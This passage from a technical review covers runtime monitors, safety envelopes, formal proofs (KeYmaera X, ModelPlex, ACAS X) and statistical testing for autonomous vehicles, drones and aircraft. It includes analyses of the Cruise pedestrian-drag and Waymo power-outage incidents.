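| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
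| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors reduced missed errors from 20.2% of images to 10.5%, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced missed errors to about 12%, so most of the improvement came from using fewer images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that remained.

This comparison is a little unfair because the ODD monitor is meant to detect conditions the designers did not intend, whether or not the network still works in them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, but they conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

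The training-data monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the images on purpose. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. With the strongest fog, the monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images, but it also rejected about 94% of the images the network got right. It mostly failed to detect a medium "frosted" blur. The network was wrong on 38.6% of the blurred images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of them, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measured.

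The internal monitor did worse on most of the degraded images. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images, but the monitor caught errors on 3.7% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied so closely to the network is affected by the same disturbances. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before this monitor makes its finer judgements.

### From a hazard to a confidence score

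An ODD monitor treats every departure from the ODD alike, though some matter far more than others. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with a hazard for their self-parking car, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and work back to the conditions that make it more likely. Rain, fog, poor light and speed affect whether the car detects the pedestrian. Speed and a wet or snowy surface affect whether it brakes in time.

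The researchers give each condition numerical grades. Fog has five, from visibility of at least 1,610 m down to less than 60 m. Speed is low below 31 km/h and high from 60 km/h. They connect the conditions to the hazard with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to it. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that software can update as sensors report new conditions. The Bayesian network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant situations and how much the outputs of the camera's neural network vary when parts of it are switched off at random. It produces a confidence score that changes as the car drives.

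Suppose that in dry daylight the detector misses a hidden pedestrian 1% of the time and the brakes act too late 0.1% of the time. If either failure causes a collision and the two are independent, the risk is about 1.1% per encounter. In heavy rain at dusk, the figures might be 10% and 2%, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%. A monitor with a risk threshold of 5% would then raise an alarm, whereas a checklist that permits both rain and dusk would not.

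The score's reliability depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Experts supply the initial values, and data from simulated drives can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the score in CARLA, a driving simulator, while a program changed the weather. They do not report how often a low score preceded a real mistake, so its accuracy as a warning is unknown.

### Why most alarms can be false

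Even a monitor that seems accurate can raise mostly false alarms if the vehicle rarely leaves its bounds. Suppose a vehicle is out of bounds for 1 minute in 1,000. Its monitor detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within bounds | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

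Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. If the vehicle stops at every alarm, it stops about once every 91 minutes. In a ten-hour day it makes six or seven stops, about six of them needless. A fleet of 500 vehicles would make about 3,000 needless stops a day, each with some risk that another driver will hit the stopped vehicle from behind. Staff who receive this many false alarms are also likely to stop taking alarms seriously.

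Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms true. Alternatively, the vehicle could stop only when two monitors agree. If each has the original error rates and they fail independently, about 90% of the joint alarms are true, but the vehicle misses about ten bad minutes instead of five. Independence is doubtful, however, because glare that confuses one camera monitor will probably confuse another.

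How likely an alarm is to be true also depends on the conditions. If the vehicle is out of bounds for 1 minute in 10 during a storm, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are true, so an alarm in a storm justifies a stronger response than one on a clear day. Designers can also start with a mild response. A vehicle that slows down for one minute at each alarm drives slowly only about 1% of the time, which is a minor drawback even if most of the alarms are false.

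### Outside the envelope, or wrong about it

Even a correct alarm may not show whether the vehicle has left its envelope or its software has the wrong envelope. Leahy and colleagues note that runtime monitors and checks for unfamiliar data were not designed to detect when a model no longer matches the vehicle or its surroundings.

A drone that slows at 3 m/s² instead of the expected 4 may have a tailwind, weakened motors or an extra load. If the tailwind is stronger than the designers assumed, the software's model of the drone is still correct, but the conditions are outside the model's limits until the wind drops. If the motors are weak, the envelope in the software is wrong in all conditions until someone repairs the drone or corrects the model.

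Leahy and colleagues recommend software that can identify the cause of an anomaly, taking extra actions to do so if necessary. For example, the drone could brake once in each direction. It would decelerate at 3 m/s² one way and 5 m/s² the other in a steady wind, but at 3 m/s² both ways with weak motors or an extra load. This test can't distinguish weak motors from an extra load, but the drone's stopping distance is the same in both cases, so it can set a safe speed without knowing the cause.

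The test takes time and space, which the drone may not have near the fence. The drone can first assume the worst plausible explanation. At 20 m/s, that means allowing 67 m to stop instead of 50 m until it has found the cause.

### A vehicle that checks its own certificate

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to organise such checks. They note that a vehicle and its surroundings both change after a regulator has certified the vehicle. Some changes make it unsafe to continue, but others are harmless, and recalling the vehicle for each one would be wasteful. They use "self-certification" to mean that the vehicle assesses whether it is still within the bounds for which the regulator certified it, not that it issues itself a new certificate.

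The design has a central decision-making program, called an agent, and four models. The self model describes the vehicle's parts and how they should behave. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the certification. The task model lists what the vehicle has to do, and the interaction model describes how it communicates with people. Monitors compare the self model with the safety model, and the agent decides what to do about any conflict.

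A self model might include the rate at which a sensor normally sends readings, such as 20 a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can treat the sensor as faulty and rely on other sensors, change the mission or notify an operator. Incorrect readings sent at the normal rate are harder to detect, and detecting them requires a self model that also describes plausible readings.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the operator at least once a second. The self model defines the antenna as working only if it can both send and receive. When the aircraft detects damage to the antenna, a monitor concludes that the aircraft can no longer report and warns the agent. That conclusion may be wrong, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as "not working", so the agent has to examine the fault further. If the aircraft can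 still send, it still meets the reporting requirement. Otherwise, the agent looks for another way to communicate and, as a last resort, makes an emergency landing.

Engineers could verify this design by modelling an environment in which any part may fail at any time and checking every state that follows. Fisher and colleagues proposed the architecture but did not test it on a vehicle. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because the documents behind a certificate are long and informal. The design also does not solve the problem Leahy and colleagues describe, that the self model may be wrong.

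### Choosing a response

Every response to an alarm depends on something that the fault may also have damaged.

| Response | What it needs | When it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slower operation | Enough control to keep going | Fast traffic is approaching from behind |
| Return | Navigation and enough energy | The way back leads through the same storm |
| Landing | A controlled descent and clear ground | There are people or traffic below |
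| Stopping | Brakes and a suitable place | The vehicle is on a railway crossing |
| Call to a person | A radio link and time for an answer | Many vehicles call at once |

For road vehicles, the usual goal is a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016 defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. A car that has stopped in a tunnel may have reached a minimal risk condition even though driving on to the exit would have been safer.

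### Landing outside the normal limits

In an emergency, a strict limit can rule out the only safe response. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed-wing aircraft that loses its engine close to the ground. It divides the aircraft's possible states into three regions. In the nominal region, airspeed is between 66 and 79 m/s. The degraded region widens this to 61 to 84 m/s, which the aircraft can tolerate briefly, with some wear and a smaller safety margin. Anything beyond that is in the critical region, which is forbidden.

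The aircraft may spend time in the degraded region as long as it stays within a budget:

∫₀^τ ℓ ds ≤ Q.

- τ is the time of touchdown, measured from the engine failure.
- ℓ is the cost per second, which is zero in the nominal region and grows as the aircraft gets further outside it.
- Q is the total cost that the designers allow.

The emergency landing envelope contains every state from which the aircraft can land safely within its budget for degraded flight, even in the worst assumed wind. A budget of 5 lasts 25 seconds at a speed that uses 0.2 per second, but less than 6 seconds at one that uses 0.9. Mballo and colleagues compute the envelope with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They prove that making degraded flight use the budget faster never enlarges the envelope, and that small changes in this rate do not change the envelope abruptly.

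In all three cost settings compared, the aircraft could land safely from a height of 30 m only if it was already in the degraded region when the engine failed. This is probably because an aircraft gliding down at no more than 3 degrees loses speed, so it has to start fast to touch down at 66 m/s or more. An envelope that banned degraded states would therefore contain no safe landing from that height.

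A designer still has to choose the cost. Mballo and colleagues searched for the least strict cost that kept the envelope from including more than 35% of the degraded region. The resulting envelope allowed safe landings from up to 33 m. But the 35% limit only restricts how many degraded states the envelope includes and doesn't measure how much damage a landing does. The researchers suggest measuring the worst flight path instead. Their model had only three state variables, and they tested it only by computation.

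### Safe for now, but unable to finish

A vehicle can stay within every safety limit and still become unable to return. Suppose a drone has battery power for 30 minutes and flies at 15 m/s through the air. A 5 m/s wind speeds it up to 20 m/s on the way out but slows it to 10 m/s on the way back. It has to turn back after 10 minutes, when it is 12 km away and needs 20 minutes to return. If its software ignores the wind and turns it back after 15 minutes, the drone runs out of power 9 km from home without having come near an obstacle or broken a speed limit.

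Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a supervisor that predicts the next few steps before a simulated car carries out a command. It checks for collisions and whether the car can still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. If the command fails any of these checks, the supervisor rejects it, and a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

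The researchers inserted faulty commands that made the car miss a checkpoint, approach a restricted zone or waste fuel. They ran each method 108 times, with varied traffic and three checkpoint layouts.

| Supervisor | Missions completed | Mission problems detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
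| Driving safety and mission, predicted | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The supervisor that checked only the present state detected many problems but completed no more missions than an unsupervised car, because it usually intervened too late. The supervisor that looked ahead had a success rate of 52% when it predicted one step and 72% when it predicted four.

Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the supervisor rejected good commands when there were no faults. The rate was 8% with four steps of prediction, 11% with six and 2% with eight. This unevenness is probably due to a small sample, since the mission success rates reported for this test are all consistent with only six runs per setting.

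In all 30 runs that the best supervisor failed to complete, the fallback had already started. Twenty-four of these runs involved a failure of driving safety and six involved a restricted zone. Dense traffic contributed to 21. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car's main weakness is recovery rather than detection, though detection was late or absent in nine of the failed runs. Slowing down in lane is a limited response, and they propose adding stronger recovery control and a planner that can find a new route. They ran all the tests in a simple driving simulator.

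### The Cruise car that moved after it had stopped

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while pulling over. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
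|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stands still with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, but the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, in which it slows to a stop |
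| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA, the car chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misjudged the collision and so chose the wrong response. Koopman notes that a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move, and the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

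An ODD monitor would probably have raised no alarm, since this was an ordinary city street and the car was below the speed limit. The cameras captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not identify them. A check on the car's motion ended the drag by detecting that the wheels were slipping, though it did not identify the cause. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 m.

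Stopping was the right response here, but the car then caused further harm by leaving a safe stop for a supposedly better one. It waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, far too short a time for anyone to intervene. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, so someone might have kept the car where it was if it had paused for ten seconds.

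Koopman recommends that after any collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the quick pullover. A short wait after a collision would hold up traffic very little, but applying the same rule to every uncertain situation could cause serious congestion.

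### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went out across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve round them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to continue. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge in requests for confirmation, and delays in answering them added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in groups.

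A procedure that had worked in smaller outages could fail in a large one because many cars request help at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 300 requests arrive evenly over an hour, hardly any car waits. If all 300 arrive at once, the last car waits seven and a half minutes. A calculation that assumes each car has problems independently misses this danger, because a power cut affects all the cars in an area together.

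A car that is unsure about a dark junction can reasonably wait for an answer, but when many cars do this at once, they block the roads that emergency vehicles need. A safety assessment of stopping therefore has to consider where the car stops and how many others are likely to stop for the same reason.

Waymo decided to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because a dark signal is less surprising during a known power cut than on a normal day. However, the change also removes some human checks at junctions where other drivers may behave unpredictably. Judging whether the benefit outweighs the loss of these checks requires knowing how often a person's answer had changed what the car did. Waymo does not report this, or how many cars stalled.

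During the Bay Area flooding of November 2026, Waymo decided to stop its whole fleet, so individual cars did not have to find a safe response on a flooded street.

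## What can be proved about the bounds, and under which assumptions?

Monitors react once something has begun to go wrong. Designers would also like to prove, before a vehicle operates, that it cannot leave its safe envelope. Every such proof has the same conditional form:

If the vehicle starts inside the envelope, and the model, disturbance limits, sensing, timing and actuators are as assumed, then it stays inside.

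The proof shows that the conclusion holds if the assumptions are true. Measurements are needed to determine whether they are true of a real vehicle.

### Five assumptions and how they fail

Suppose the drone near the geofence flies at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and makes a new decision every 0.1 s. It needs 50 m to stop and may cover 2 m before its next decision, so a proof can guarantee that it stays inside if it starts braking at least 52 m from the fence. The table changes one assumption at a time.

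| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted | What happens instead | Distance at which the drone must brake (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Full braking starts at once | Braking builds up over half a second | 57 |
| Disturbance limits | No wind pushes the drone towards the fence | A gust cancels 1 m/s² of braking | 69 |
| Sensing | The measured distance is exact | The sensor reads 10 m too high | 62 on the sensor |
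| Timing | A decision every 0.1 s | The computer is busy for a second | 70 |
| Actuators | The motors can brake at 4 m/s² | A fault halves the braking | 102 |

In every row, a drone that brakes at 52 m crosses the fence, and the theorem is still true.

Models fail because engineers leave things out to keep the equations manageable. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested broke its limit for this reason. The assumed limits on disturbances usually come from past measurements, which a worse storm can exceed. Assumed limits on what other people will do are even less certain.

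Engineers can allow for a known sensor error by subtracting it from the measured distance, but this does not help if the sensor fails to detect an object.

Deadlines are particularly hard to guarantee for AI software. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, explain that the usual methods are designed for tasks that repeat regularly and take about as long on each run. AI tasks may start at irregular moments, need a lot of computation and run on several kinds of processor. They therefore propose setting bounds on both timing and function before flight, and monitoring both in flight.

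Actuators wear out, overheat or lose power. In a system that only advises a pilot, the pilot is in effect the actuator and may not follow the advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

These failures can also occur together. A cold storm can weaken a battery, bring stronger gusts and obscure a camera all at once.

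### Proving facts about software and motion together

A controller changes its commands in steps, but the vehicle moves continuously between them. Engineers call such a mixture a hybrid system. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for these systems and KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs written in it. For the drone, the claim has this shape:

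v² ≤ 2bd → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

- The left side is the starting condition, that the drone is inside its envelope. As before, v is its speed towards the fence, d its distance from the fence and b its hardest braking.
- "Control" is a choice between full braking and any other acceleration that passes a test. The test is whether the drone could still stop in time after holding that acceleration for one cycle.
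- "Motion" is a pair of differential equations, d′ = −v and v′ = a, which run for at most 0.1 s or until the drone stops. Here a is the chosen acceleration.
- The star means that the cycle repeats any number of times.
- The square brackets mean "after every possible run".

The proof depends on the invariant v² ≤ 2bd, a statement that stays true from cycle to cycle. It is true at the start by assumption. Under full braking, 2bd − v² does not change, so the invariant stays true. Under any other acceleration, the test has already ensured that the invariant will be true at the end of the cycle. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies that d is never negative, so the drone is inside the fence. This holds for any number of cycles and any positive b.

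The proof does not depend on how the drone chooses among the accelerations that pass the test, so it also covers a nominal controller that continues to learn.

Writing such a proof also exposes assumptions that seemed too obvious to state. Platzer's example is the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false if somebody throws the ball upwards at the start or if it gains speed when it bounces, so the proof has to rule out both cases.

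Anyone relying on the result must also trust the software that checked it. According to CPS-VO's *KeYmaera X* page, the tool keeps all the reasoning on which correctness depends in a core of about 1,700 lines of code, few enough for people to inspect closely. Large proofs may also depend on a separate program for the arithmetic.

### Turning the assumptions into checks

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives a runtime check from the proved model. *Slow Down, Move Over* explains that the check takes an earlier and a later measured state and tests whether the model allows the change from the first to the second. If it does, and the proof covers the earlier state, the later state is also safe.

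Suppose the drone is 60 m from the fence at 20 m/s and brakes fully for 0.1 s. In the model, it is then flying at 19.6 m/s, 58.02 m from the fence. If its measured speed is 19.7 m/s, it is braking at 3 m/s² instead of the model's 4 m/s², so the proof no longer applies and a backup controller has to take over.

ModelPlex derives the conditions for a motion monitor like this from the model and proves that they are sufficient. An engineer writing the monitor by hand might forget a condition that the proof needs. ModelPlex can also check a command before the drone carries it out, which prevents a bad decision from taking effect.

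A check on the motion, by contrast, comes after the fact, when the drone may already be too close to the fence to stop.

Sensor noise complicates the comparison because measured values almost never match a prediction exactly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure the true state only in part. However, allowing for noise can delay the detection of a fault. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the reading of 19.7 m/s is no longer suspicious, and the fault becomes visible only after several cycles, when the difference from the prediction has grown larger than the noise.

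### ACAS X: a proof and billions of counterexamples

The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to replace the collision-avoidance system on airliners with ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The advice comes from a huge table of scores that a program calculated in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert. Nobody wrote the advice as a set of rules, so verifying it resembles verifying a learned controller.

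Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table indirectly in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. For each kind of advice, they worked out where the other aircraft can be for the advice to be safe. They proved in KeYmaera X that an aircraft following only safe advice never comes within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at 648 billion points, which took 480 processor cores about eight days.

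In a simple example of a safe region, two aircraft at the same height approach each other head-on at 1,000 feet per second, and one receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If its pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, it takes about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet, so the advice is safe if the two aircraft are more than about 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, they must be more than about 11,050 feet apart. The full model is stricter because it also allows for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

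The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's aircraft does not turn, and that the pilot obeys within the stated delay. The comparison with the table also assumes that the system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) had already compared the same version of the table with its safe regions, for a pilot who responds after three seconds. At 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, the table's advice failed the safety condition although other advice would have met it. The remaining 97.7% includes points at which no advice met the condition, so it is not a safety score. The 2016 paper reports a similar number of counterexamples, but among only the 196 billion points at which the system had given no earlier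 advice, which makes the share nearly 8%.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart and closing slowly, at 180 feet per second. If both carried on, the first would pass about 1,000 feet above the second. But the table's advice is not to climb, and if the pilot levels off, the two aircraft come within 67 feet vertically about 22 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. They had also found similar behaviour in simulations, independently of the proof.

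Most of the 15 billion cases are less serious than they appear, because the safety condition assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, while ACAS X can change its advice every second. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for advice that a later instruction can still correct. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14% of all points.

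In one of these cases, the intruder is 300 feet above and 1,500 feet away, and both aircraft are descending. The table's advice is to keep descending. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest available advice is 2,500, so the aircraft cannot get clear in time by descending, though it could have by climbing.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification, because it covers only the stored points, and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Suppose advice A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. A scores highest at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so ACAS X would choose C, which a check of the stored points would never have examined.

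Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre. The original theorem remains useful because its safe regions do not depend on any version of the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the theorem to show how a proof for one description of a safe region carries over to an equivalent description that is easier to compute.

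### Checking a neural network

A verification tool can also check a neural network against a safety condition at every state in a region, even though the region contains infinitely many states. It does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit in a braking network calculates 0.5v − 0.1d and replaces any negative result with zero. For speeds v from 19 to 20 m/s and distances d from 50 to 51 m, its lowest possible result is 0.5 × 19 − 0.1 × 51 = 4.4 and its highest is 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 5.0. The tool repeats this for every unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the network's final command.

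If the lowest possible command is at least 4 m/s² of braking, the network brakes hard enough everywhere in the region. But if the calculated range is 3.5 to 5.5 m/s², the result is inconclusive, because that range may be wider than the true one. Ranges tend to grow from layer to layer because the calculation treats units as independent even when they share the same inputs. If the result is inconclusive, the tool can divide the region into smaller boxes and try again, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid.

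To verify a learned value function, a tool must check that every state labelled safe has a command that keeps the vehicle among the safe states. For a camera network, nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a tool can usually prove only that small changes to a given image do not change the network's result.

When a complete check is impractical, engineers can test randomly chosen states. If N independent samples contain no failure, then with confidence 1 − β the true failure probability is at most ε, provided that

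(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% requires at least 2,995 samples. This number does not depend on how many state variables the vehicle has, which makes sampling attractive when there are too many variables for a grid.

### Why 99.9% of sampled states is not every state

A result of "99.9% safe" applies to the distribution the engineers sampled from. Suppose they sample distances from 0 to 200 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s uniformly, and the network's only error is to underestimate the stopping distance by 3 m at speeds between 19 and 21 m/s. The network then mislabels 3 × 2 = 6 of the 6,000 units of area they sampled, or 0.1%. But a drone that always approaches the fence at 20 m/s and relies on the network to decide when to brake will cross the fence on every flight.

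Such errors are especially likely near the boundary of the envelope, where a nominal controller designed to drive as fast as possible will often keep the vehicle. The percentage also depends on the denominator. If only a tenth of all states are labelled safe, an error in 0.1% of all states can mean an error in 1% of those labelled safe.

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) presents a way to correct a learned set with fewer tests. Its example is a simulated race in which one drone tries to overtake another and reach a gate. The set contains the states from which the overtaking drone's learned controller succeeds within 30 steps without breaking a limit.

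Deglurkar and colleagues' method starts from the learned set and repeatedly picks a state to simulate, usually one near the boundary, where a wrong label is most likely. It updates the set after each simulation. The usual statistical formula requires independent samples, so it does not apply to states chosen this way. They therefore use a separate set of random states to measure how well the method predicts its own errors, and derive a bound that accounts for how the tests were chosen.

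With about 90% confidence, the final set mislabels at most about 10% of uniformly sampled states when two state variables vary, 17% when three vary and 21% when four vary. The full problem has 12 variables, and the others stayed fixed. Each successful run needed at most about 220 simulated states. The comparison includes only the runs that finished within 70 rounds of choosing a state.

Two older sampling methods gave much tighter bounds, some as low as 0.3%, but those bounds cover only unsafe states labelled as safe. The new method's bound also covers safe states labelled as unsafe. The tightest bounds also needed the most samples. The new method balanced the two kinds of error better because it can change the shape of the set, while the older methods can only shrink or enlarge it. A bound of 10 to 21% is still far too weak to justify relying on the set alone near people. It also applies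 only to the simulated opponent, which followed a fixed controller and did not try to cause a collision.

### A clearance envelope for landing a helicopter

An envelope can also describe a task that now depends on a pilot's judgement. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a University of Maryland dissertation, defines one for landing a large helicopter at an unprepared site. US Navy pilots check the site's size, slope and elevation, the wind, the escape route and the power available. Costello interviewed senior officers who qualify these pilots and turned the checklist into eight pass-or-fail assessments.

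For one type of helicopter, the site must contain a clear circle 75 feet across, the crosswind must be below 5 knots and the engines must have at least 10% of their power in reserve. The helicopter may land only if it passes all eight assessments, which is one of 256 possible combinations of results. It must also keep checking until it touches down, and fly its escape route if a condition fails. On an empty football field many spots would pass, and the clearance would cover all of them, although nobody could predict which one the software would choose.

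Costello used PVS, another theorem prover, to check the logic, for example that excessive wind always makes a site invalid. Four naval commanders agreed that the assessments would be sufficient if their assumptions held. But the proof treats "the site is clear of obstructions" as either true or false and does not cover how this is determined from sensor data. Costello also states that the work is not a formal verification of the software.

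The dissertation also examines data from 21 flights of an autonomous UH-1 helicopter built by Aurora Flight Sciences, with a safety pilot aboard. These flights did not test the proved specification, because they used a separate demonstration system that did not check elevation or reserve power.

In six flights under controlled conditions, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem. In 15 flights at a Marine Corps base in the Californian desert, it made 46 more. There it rejected some sites that the safety pilot considered usable, because it treated small shrubs as obstacles. It also once avoided sandbags that Marines had laid out to mark its landing site. Its landing limits kept it safe but often prevented it from doing its job. Costello judged the system unsuitable for the task, and the senior officers he consulted agreed.

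The more dangerous failures happened outside the landing task. On two flights, in December 2017 and January 2018, the safety pilot took over because the helicopter was flying towards trees. The laser sensor detected obstacles quickly, but the data took seconds to reach the software that planned the route. Engineers added a delay at take-off and the problem did not recur. A proof about landing sites would not have prevented either incident, and a proof about the route planner would have relied on a false assumption about how quickly the data arrived.

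### The pedestrian who is missing from the model

Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to verify perception, decisions or control separately, but that connecting the results is difficult. A proof about braking uses positions and speeds, while a camera produces pixels. The proof can therefore show that the car stops at least 3 m from every position on its list of pedestrians, but not that it stops at least 3 m from every actual pedestrian.

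If the camera misses someone, that person is not on the list, so the car can obey every proved rule and still hit them. A ModelPlex check might not raise an alarm, because the car's measured speed and position would match the model of an empty road. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had a similar gap, because its software had not identified the person underneath it.

Connecting the levels therefore requires evidence about the camera. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, even a flawless proof about braking does not protect that pedestrian. The miss rate also depends on light, clothing and weather, so an average may hide a much higher rate at night. Leahy and colleagues add that it is unclear how to verify that a vehicle's internal picture of its surroundings is accurate.

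### Are conditional proofs worth having?

In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues recommend theorem proving as a complement to the usual methods, because complex software can behave differently after slight changes in conditions. A proof covers every combination of conditions in the model, including critical ones that a test programme may miss. It also helps investigators find the cause of a failure. If a drone with a correctly implemented, proved supervisor crosses its fence, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, and investigators can start with that list. The ACAS X work produced useful results even though the system failed the comparison at billions of points.

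People may remember a proof's conclusion and forget its conditions. Jeannin and colleagues write that their method can prove ACAS X "absolutely safe" for some configurations, and add in the same sentence that this is relative to a precise model. A sales brochure could easily quote only the first part. Proofs may also draw attention to the parts of a vehicle that are easiest to describe mathematically, such as braking, and away from perception, where the evidence is weaker. An operator who trusts a proof may also remove safety margins that protected against errors in the model.

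These objections are a reason to publish the proof with its assumptions and what supports each one. For the geofence drone, a runtime check can cover the assumption about braking, and a margin can allow for ordinary gusts and position errors. If nothing on board can detect a false satellite signal, the operator should state that the guarantee does not apply when someone transmits one.

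## How much testing shows where the bounds lie?

A proof rests on assumptions that only measurements can support, and some parts of a vehicle, such as its camera software, are too complicated to prove much about. Tests are therefore needed to answer two separate questions: whether the vehicle is safe enough inside its bounds, and whether the bounds are in the right place. If the delivery van drives for a million hours in light rain without a crash, that is good evidence that it is safe in light rain, but it does not show whether the van's rain limit should be 5, 10 or 20 mm/h.

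### Three million hours without an accident

Suppose accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. If we divide a test of T hours into N short intervals, each has an accident probability of λT/N. The probability of no accident in any of them is (1 − λT/N)ᴺ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter.

A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below λ needs a test that a vehicle at or above that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

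e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a limit of one accident per million hours, T is about 3 million hours. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would take 3.4 years to complete them, and 3,800 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take 66 days.

Vehicles that are safer than required often fail this test too. One with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million hours without an accident, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows one accident fails fewer of these vehicles but takes about 4.7 million hours.

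### When the software or the weather changes

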